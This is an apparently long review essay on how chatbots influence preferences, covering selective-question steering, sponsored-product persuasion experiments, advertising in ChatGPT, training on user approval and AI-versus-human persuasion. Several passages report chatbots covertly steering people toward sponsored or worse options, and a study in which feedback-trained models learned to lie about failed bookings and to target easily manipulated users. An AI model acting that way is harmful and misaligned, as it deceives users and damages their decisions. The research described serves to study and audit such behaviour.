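A chatbot that recommends nothing still has to decide what to mention. If the hiker asks what matters in a pair of boots, it could name weight, grip, ankle support, price, repairs, warmth and a dozen other things. A complete list would be too long to help her, so any helper will leave some out and put one first. Giving both sides equal space still requires someone to decide what the sides are. A balanced comparison of light boots with sturdy ones may leave out the option of borrowing a pair.

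Researchers could instead call a helper neutral if it leaves people, on average, where they would have ended up without it. In the experiments on values and on feminism, the chatbots with no side to take both failed this test, at least briefly. However, the test depends on what people would have done otherwise. Rahman and colleagues compared conversation with reading a passage, while Frantzi and colleagues compared it with speaking alone. Someone constructing a preference might reach one answer after reading reviews and another after a long walk, and neither is obviously the answer she would have reached uninfluenced. A helper that supplies accurate facts should also change the minds of people who had the facts wrong.

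Designers could vary the order in which a chatbot lists considerations so that hikers as a group don't drift towards light boots. But each hiker would still read the considerations in one order, and that order might affect her choice.

A human helper would also have to choose what to mention. A friend who hikes will probably begin with whatever went wrong on her last trip. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with a human stranger changed people's stated choices more than five minutes with an AI did. Rahman and colleagues did not test human thinking partners, so a person with the same instructions might have shifted values just as far.

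The bigger difference between chatbots and friends may be that chatbots give different people more similar help. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the replies one model gave to different people were much more similar in meaning than the messages those people had sent, and all three models shifted values in nearly the same direction. Friends have different slants, which probably cancel out to some extent across a population. Any one friend may be no more neutral than a chatbot, but the hiker probably knows her friend's tastes and can allow for them.

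Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his. The hiker could do the same and compare her notes with what she wants after the conversation. But if she has never thought about boots, she may have little to write down.

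## Product recommendations: helping people decide and steering them

A hiker who asks a chatbot about boots without knowing what she wants needs someone to tell her which features might matter. The chatbot can ask her questions, show her some boots or explain their features. A shop that wants to sell one particular pair can do the same three things, so a transcript may look much the same whether the chatbot is helping her decide or steering her.

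### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues sort product features by what a shopper needs before she can form a preference about them. She can state some preferences, such as her size or budget, as soon as someone asks. She recognises others only when she sees real options, so she may not know whether she likes a high ankle until she has looked at a few pairs of boots. Other features, such as lug depth or whether a sweater is made of viscose or lyocell, mean nothing to her until someone explains them. Economists call these three types search, experience and credence features.

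Saracay and colleagues build a model on this, in which a simulated shopper starts with a short list of features she has a view on. Each message from the chatbot may lengthen the list. A question adds only features she could already have given a view on. Examples can add features she needs to see before she can form a view, and explanations can add features she needs to understand first. At the end, she judges the recommended products only by the features on her list. A chatbot that asks the hiker twenty questions and explains nothing may therefore leave her unable to recognise the right boots when she sees them.

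To check the model against real people, the researchers had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater and took them through ten features, such as neckline and material. For each, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Apart from whether the sweater was for men or women, no feature fell into the same group for every participant, so a fixed script would not suit everyone.

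These percentages show that people could answer after getting help, but not that the answers suited them. The researchers counted any preference a participant typed in, and someone who has just asked for an explanation may feel obliged to give an answer. An explanation that listed only viscose's advantages could have scored as well as a fair one.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books). Each shopper has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly. A chatbot talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target. None of the five models tested succeeded with more than 56% of shoppers on any catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when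 it had to rely on conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but did not volunteer explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced the chatbots' product descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. All five models are older than today's best, so the scores probably understate what current chatbots can do.

Every simulated shopper has a target item from the start, so a chatbot that persuades her to choose a different sweater fails, even if she would have loved it. The target may not purely reflect taste either, since the real customer may have bought the item because a shop promoted it. The benchmark can detect a chatbot that teaches shoppers too little, but it can't distinguish help from steering when a shopper has no target. Steering means moving a person toward an option that serves the system's operator, whether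 or not it suits her.

### How a question can steer

A chatbot can steer someone without saying anything false or recommending anything she has not, in a sense, asked for. Li (2026) demonstrates this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with simulated shoppers choosing between two products. A language model asked each shopper one question, the shopper answered honestly, and a separate recommender chose a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

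In one of Li's examples, a chatbot helps shoppers choose between two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the other pair is better on another feature and costs less, and both have the same battery life. The chatbot asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One shopper cares mostly about comfort. Another cares mostly about the feature the chatbot left out, but she also values comfort over battery life, so both truthfully answer "comfort". The chatbot recommends the sponsored pair to both, although the second shopper would have been better off with the other pair.

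Li tested 40 such cases. After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the share rose to 70%. The one-sided questions left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A language model judged 20 of the resulting conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but it also flagged that the questions had left out the main trade-off. An auditor would therefore have to examine the chatbot's questions as well as its recommendations.

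No choices changed when Li gave the questioner a milder instruction, telling it that the platform benefited from one product but that it should stay helpful. So a commercial interest does not automatically distort a chatbot's questions, at least with the model Li used. No people took part, and Li invented the shoppers' preferences, so the experiment shows how this kind of steering could work, not how often it happens.

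The order of questions can matter too. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot repeatedly divides the available products into groups and asks the user which group she prefers. She does not know the products yet and can sense only the average appeal of each group, so she picks the group with the highest average. The conversation ends when she picks a group with only one product.

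Suppose a shop stocks four pairs of boots that a hiker would value at 10, 7, 2 and 1 if she knew them well, and it earns most on the pair worth 7. Its chatbot asks whether she would like that pair or something else. The other three are worth (10 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 4.3, on average, so she takes the pair worth 7. She never looks closely at the pair worth 10, and she never has reason to regret her answer. If the chatbot had offered the pair worth 10 first, she would have taken it.

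Banchio and colleagues prove that this power has a limit. She always picks a group at least as good as the average of what remains, so that average never falls as the conversation goes on. She therefore ends up with something worth at least the average of the whole stock, which is 5 here, and no sequence of questions can lead her to the pairs worth 2 or 1.

The shop also has to guess what she likes. If she rejects the pair it suggests, that removes an unappealing option and raises the average that its next suggestion must beat. Whatever fixed order of suggestions the shop uses, it will do badly with some customers. Banchio and colleagues show that it does better to choose its first suggestion partly at random. With *n* products, the shop can then guarantee that it earns, on average, at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it would earn if it knew her tastes. With four pairs of boots, that is at least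 a third.

Real shoppers are less passive than the hiker in this example, who could recognise a brand or ask to see all four pairs at once. Her values are also fixed and waiting to be discovered, as in the benchmark, whereas someone constructing a preference may come to value the pair at 7 or 10 depending on what the chatbot emphasises. Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, points out that the same mechanism is useful when the assistant's goals match the user's. An assistant that asks about meat or fish, then about budget, can find someone a good restaurant quickly.

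### Experiments with sponsored products

Researchers studied biased recommendations before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues raised or lowered ratings of television programmes and jokes, then presented them to people as a recommender system's ratings. After people watched the programmes or read the jokes, their own ratings shifted towards the false ones, similar to the anchoring effect seen with prices.

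A chatbot can also respond to objections. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to favour one product subtly, but not to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% did not notice the steering. The steering also influenced those who noticed it, though less strongly. The purchases were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following the assistant's suggestion.

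In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search engine and others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books on display to promote, then asked readers afterwards whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which books. The detection score below is the share of the books a reader named that were actually sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

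| How the system promoted books | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

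Readers choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so a chatbot that only showed these books first had little effect. Most of the difference came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. With labels, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points. That could have been chance, but the margin of error is also consistent with a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues ran the versions with labels and with hidden persuasion a few weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two groups are a little less reliable.

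Much of the chatbots' persuasion consisted of playing down books without a sponsor. They attached caveats to these books and described them briefly, while descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. But it fits query theory, since a reader who hears several reasons for one book and a reservation about another has more to recall in favour of the first.

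After choosing, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. However, the books cost $7.40 on average, and most readers still took the dollar. Many of them seem to have cared little which book they got, and people who care little are easy to influence. The choice between a book and a dollar also doesn't show whether a reader would have preferred a different book. When the researchers explained the experiment and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group.

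### When the promoted option is worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studies a choice that has a correct answer, whereas nobody can say which of 5,495 novels was right for a particular reader. Each investor decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, up to 100 units, and then chose between two providers that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final sum, and the other charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final sum.

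An investor who pays in 45 units gets the equivalent of (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1 units, from the first provider and (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8, from the second. For a payment of 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. The better provider therefore depends on the size of the payment, but not on how the market moves or how much risk the investor likes, so an investor who is unsure which to choose needs only this calculation to decide.

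Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The share was 87% when a chatbot promoted that provider and 34% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot persuaded people to choose the worse provider even though its underlying model, GPT-5 mini, picked the better one 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. Human advisers who stood to earn a commission also swayed investors, but less.

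Greubel and colleagues told another group that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, 90% chose it, and when the chatbot promoted the worse one, 35% still chose the better one. The researchers had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical, but they did not say which choice earned the bonus, so even a suspicious investor could not tell whether the advice was bad.

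In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots hidden motives in a wider range of decisions. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations, some about purchases and others about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again. Some chatbots tried to help, while others covertly promoted a harmful option.

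In the financial situations, people who talked to a manipulative chatbot switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. The paper gives two figures for the helpful chatbot, 36% in its summary and 28% in its results. In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42% with a manipulative chatbot and 13% with a helpful one. Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency, did not raise these rates. Three of the four options were harmful, so anyone who changed their mind for any reason was likely to choose a harmful one. This may partly explain why many people did so even with the helpful chatbot, and it makes the difference between the chatbots more informative than either rate alone.

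In the financial situations, 32% of cases with the helpful chatbot ended with a switch to the best option, compared with about 5% with the manipulative chatbots. Like the index fund study, this one found that conversation could improve or damage decisions, depending on the goal the researchers had set.

A chatbot may raise spending even without instructions to do so. In Zac and Gal's experiment, 265 people had €15 to buy clothing on Amazon and could keep what they did not spend. Those who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search. People whose ChatGPT was instructed to promote more expensive products spent the most, averaging over €1 more than the search group. The products had similar customer ratings in every group, though ratings are a rough guide to quality and some buyers may have got a shirt they liked better. People who used AI reported less trust in it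 and found the task harder, so they were not simply paying extra for a more pleasant way to shop.

Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to which products people saw. Amazon's own search favours best-sellers, while the chatbots tended to suggest well-known brands, which often cost more. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek with more than 2,000 questions on topics such as running shoes and hotel chains, and found a related pattern. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American brands and places, whether the question suited a bargain hunter or someone interested in new technology. The Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. No company had paid for these recommendations. First-time buyers are probably the least able to notice such a pattern, because they don't know which brands are missing.

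### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users of ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 and at first required advertisers to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. By late August it had about 20,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with advertisements at 89 and ChatGPT's weekly users at over 1.2 billion. Only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the advertisements, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

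Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers. A search engine, by contrast, matches advertisements to a few typed words. A hiker may begin with no idea what she wants and, ten minutes later, be looking for light waterproof boots under $200. An advertiser can then reach her just after she has formed that preference, possibly with ChatGPT's help.

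In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which announced advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to advertisers by saying it can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". OpenAI also says that advertisements are always labelled and separate from the answers, and do not influence what ChatGPT recommends. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports an OpenAI executive's remark that about a fifth of weekly users show some intention to buy.

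If OpenAI keeps to this separation, ChatGPT with advertisements is more like the chatbot that showed sponsored books first than the one instructed to persuade. In that case, the evidence suggests that the advertisements have a modest effect on what people choose. The 61% figure from the book experiment would be a poor estimate of their effect today, but it indicates how much a company could gain by letting sponsors influence the chatbot's replies. Any company that sells both advice and advertising has a lasting incentive to do this.

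Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was steering shoppers. In Li's headphone example, the same question, answer and recommendation served one shopper well and another badly, and an auditor could not tell from the transcript which shopper had been served well. Comparing many conversations would help. If a chatbot began asking hikers about weight more often after a maker of light boots bought advertising, the change would show up across thousands of conversations, even if no single one looked odd.

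### Training on user approval

A chatbot could also learn to steer people even with no advertiser involved. Companies collect user ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a reply, and can train a model to produce more of the replies people rate highly. If people approve of replies that flatter or mislead them, the training will reward flattery and misleading claims, even if the company didn't intend it.

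In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. One kind of assistant, for example, learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking had failed. In another test, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with nearly everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could have missed the problem.

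Those users were simulated, but OpenAI had a milder form of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update also included other changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

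The experiment by Sabour and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that approval is a reliable sign of good advice. In the emotional situations, 86.4% of people found the simpler manipulative chatbot helpful and 87.1% found the well-meaning one helpful, so a company training on those ratings could barely have told the two apart. In the financial situations the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%, so training on the ratings would have favoured the better adviser.

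People do not always prefer a chatbot that flatters them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. The influence of bad advice may depend largely on whether people can find out that it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of science and logic questions with an AI that was always right or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not, the reliable AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they followed the unreliable AI at least as readily. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked with successful persuasion.

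Like the people who never saw the answers, a shopper usually rates a chatbot's advice without knowing whether it was good. The hiker gives her thumbs-up before the boots arrive, when she can judge only whether the conversation was pleasant and the reasons sounded sensible. A company could ask her again after a month of walking, when she would know whether the boots leaked or gave her blisters. She still might not know whether the lugs suited the ground she walks on, and she couldn't compare the boots with the pair the chatbot never mentioned.

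## How persuasion by AI differs from persuasion by people

Shop assistants on commission can also flatter customers, ask leading questions and avoid showing them rival products, so researchers have to compare AI with people doing the same job to find out what it adds. Early comparisons found little difference. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could have been due to chance.

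The studies behind that average differ widely. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven tested a single written message, which gives an AI no chance to answer objections. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the model and the topic, AI did better in conversation than in single messages, but 12 results are too few for an analysis with that many factors.

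### More facts in less time

Later experiments compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved opinions.

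| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

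The AI's main advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more.

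The restriction changed both the length and the speed of replies, so it is unclear whether the extra claims persuaded people or whether long, instant replies gave them less chance to think of objections. The chat software may also have favoured the AI, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply, as online salespeople usually can.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers supports the idea that facts make AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model more persuasive, using conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than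 either group.

Extra training also made AI more persuasive. The researchers built a system that predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and it raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, about 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

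In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). Someone buying her first boots often both knows little about them and is unsure what she wants, though the two are different. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

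Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why messages with more claims are more persuasive. An AI that lists 37 facts about boots is more likely to mention the one that matters to a particular hiker, such as that a stiff sole is tiring on roads. In that case she has learned something about what she wants. But she may instead take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of the facts, and then she learns very little from her new preference.

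The AI also persuaded people to donate more real money than human canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, so the result may not carry over to large donations.

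### Arguing back

People may also behave differently towards an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but an AI wrote every reply and always argued against the person's starting position.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in arguing with it. People who argue have to think of reasons for their own side, which makes them harder to persuade.

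The experimenters tested this explanation by changing how much people argued. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner, the AI label made less difference. Tomaino adds that the AI label lost its advantage when participants received a single message that they could not reply to.

Arguing with an AI sometimes changes its answer, but not always. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which a language model defended its answer harder the more they challenged it. Sycophantic chatbots, however, often change their answers to match the user's view.

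Other experiments found no advantage for the AI label. *Artificial Influence?* reports a study of 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Treated participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told them their partner was ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. The ChatGPT label did not make people significantly less certain of their belief than the fellow-respondent label did, while the expert label worked better. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) discusses her own study of this design and suggests that the content of the messages may matter more than who people think wrote them.

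*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* supports the same conclusion. In this experiment with 955 people, an AI argued against a doubtful belief that each person held. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the reduction in belief did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

The subject of the conversation may explain why the studies disagree. Evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, whoever presents it, and people have good reason to give an expert's evidence more weight. There is no factually correct time for someone to exercise, so the outcome may depend more on whether she bothers to defend her preference. If so, the experiments on exercise are the better guide to persuasion about which boots to choose. But the studies also differed in many other ways, so a single experiment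 covering both kinds of subject would be a much better test of this explanation.

Labelling the partner as AI is unlikely to explain why AI was more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers, because participants in those experiments did not know whether their partner was human. In an earlier experiment covered by the magazine Reason, people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. They were guessing, though, and something about the conversation may have affected both their guess and their opinion.

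A hiker with no view about the weight of boots has no opinion to defend, so a label saying that advice came from an AI may matter little to her. It could matter more if she leans weakly towards leather. When a friend recommends synthetic boots, she might object that leather lasts longer, and realise as she says it that she cares about durability. If she reads a chatbot's case for synthetic boots without replying, she may never think of durability.

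### Advice that people liked but that changed little

AI can win people's approval without changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), more than 400 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

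People rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by at least 0.9 standard deviations. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its results are consistent with the AI having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

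Unlike the AI that raised money for Save the Children, these AI advisers had no instructions to push for a particular amount. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tests. In conversation, however, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the views of the people it was advising.

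The AI's frequent affirmation helps explain its good ratings. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People also rated both human and AI advisers as less manipulative when the advisers seemed to agree with them. But agreement is a poor test of honesty, because an adviser with something to sell can agree just as easily.

Everyone who received advice had named an amount before the conversation began, so most probably had a view for the AI to adapt to. Someone with no amount in mind gives the AI less to adapt to, so its own leaning might have more influence. Maier and colleagues did not test this, but if it is true, their result may understate the AI's influence on people who ask for advice before they have formed a preference.

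### One adviser for millions of people

Suppose a million hikers each ask a different friend about boots, and each friend has a slant that moves the hiker's rating of light boots up or down. If the slants average zero, have an SD of 10 points and are independent of one another, they almost cancel out, and the average shift across all the hikers has an SD of 10 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If the hikers all ask the same chatbot instead, and it has a slant of 1 point towards light boots, their average rating rises by 1 point. That is about 100 times the typical average shift from the friends, even though the chatbot is far more neutral than a typical friend.

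A small slant could change many choices among people who are nearly indifferent. On the logistic curve, a slant that adds 0.1 to the appeal of light boots raises the share of hikers choosing them from 50% to 52.5%, or 25,000 more pairs per million hikers.

The arithmetic exaggerates the contrast between friends and chatbots. Friends read the same magazines and see the same advertisements, so their slants do not cancel out completely. A chatbot's advice also varies with the user, as it did in the experiment on donations. Chatbots do seem to share some slants, as Rahman and colleagues found with values, but a shared slant in an experiment does not show that a whole population's preferences have drifted.

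Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could concentrate power among organisations that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Their experiments did not test these predictions.

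When a million people receive the same slant, a hiker among them may lose an independent second opinion, though the slant itself does her no more harm than if she alone had received it. In the averaging model, one friend's suggestion of 70 moved her to 66, and the same suggestion from a second, equally reliable friend should move her to about 68. But if both friends are repeating what the same chatbot told them, the second adds no information, and she should stay at 66. If she doesn't know where their advice came from, she will become too confident.

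### Privacy, memory and reputation

An advertiser's rivals can see a public advertisement and answer it, but they cannot see what a chatbot tells a user. A friend's advice is also private, but it reaches few people. The worry is that a chatbot can advise millions of people privately. This worry is based on how chatbots work; none of the experiments compared private and public persuasion.

Privacy may help people who are unsure. Participants in the donation experiment asked the AI more questions about the charity and the ethics of their decision than they asked human advisers, and they asked for advice more openly. They may have felt less embarrassed, or expected better answers. A hiker who would not admit to a shop assistant that she doesn't know what lugs are can ask a chatbot.

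A chatbot can also remember what a user has said before and could use it to tailor its arguments, but tailoring has had small effects so far. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which highly customised messages seemed to work no better than a single basic argument. However, in the debate experiment that Reason covered, personal information made the AI more persuasive but did not help human debaters.

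The 2025 study gave its models details such as a person's age, political views and reasons for an opinion. Months of conversation might reveal much more, including that a hiker once sprained her ankle and is short of money. Remembering such details could improve a chatbot's advice, but it could also turn a passing interest into a fixed assumption, so that the chatbot keeps recommending light boots because she once asked about them. There is little evidence yet for either effect.

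A friend who recommends painful boots will probably hear complaints about them. A chatbot has no friendship to lose and earns no commission, although the company that runs it may profit from a sale. *Artificial Influence?* offers little support for the idea that people therefore treat a chatbot's advice as impartial, since the AI label did not work better on people who saw AI as more objective or knowledgeable. The lack of a visible stake may still matter to someone who is unsure. She knows to discount advice from a shop assistant on commission, but she has to guess whose interests a chatbot's advice serves and how much to discount it.

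### What people still do better

Human persuaders may be better than AI at learning about the person they are talking to. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 was more persuasive, partly because it gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, but the humans were better at asking questions about the other person. If a hiker does not know what she wants, asking where she plans to walk may help her more than giving her ten more facts. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may ask better questions.

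The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI while using roughly a fifth fewer words. Their messages were about as long as the AI's, but their conversations averaged 4.7 exchanges, compared with 6.4 for the AI.

The common idea that people have an emotional advantage over AI has less support. Hölbling and colleagues noted that human messages in the studies they reviewed were usually more vivid and personal, and argued that people keep an advantage where emotion and relationships matter. But in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. In the policy experiments, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

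All of these conversations were typed exchanges between strangers. People might be more persuasive in speech or face to face, although recent studies of political messages have found only a small benefit from video. Trust built over years could matter more. A friend who has walked with the hiker knows how fast she goes and what she complains about, and the hiker knows how good the friend's past advice has been. A boot fitter can also watch her walk down a ramp and notice her toes hitting the front of the boot, which she might not think to mention to a chatbot.

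## How long the effects last and how large they are in daily use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot and measured their views within minutes of the conversation. The results show how much a chatbot can change the views of people who are already reading its arguments, but not how often such conversations happen in ordinary use or how much of the change remains a month later.

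### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, which lasted eight weeks. The researchers paid them $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any topic.

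The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because many Americans probably have no settled view of it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They gave 1,422 people a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against whatever view of UBI they already held. The chatbot was instructed to bring up UBI only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and to keep its argument to a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

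Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the chatbot's side, with a margin of error from zero to 0.07. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. The open conversation shifted this vote by 21 percentage points. The quiet version shifted it by 1 point, which could have been chance.

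### Why the quiet version did so little

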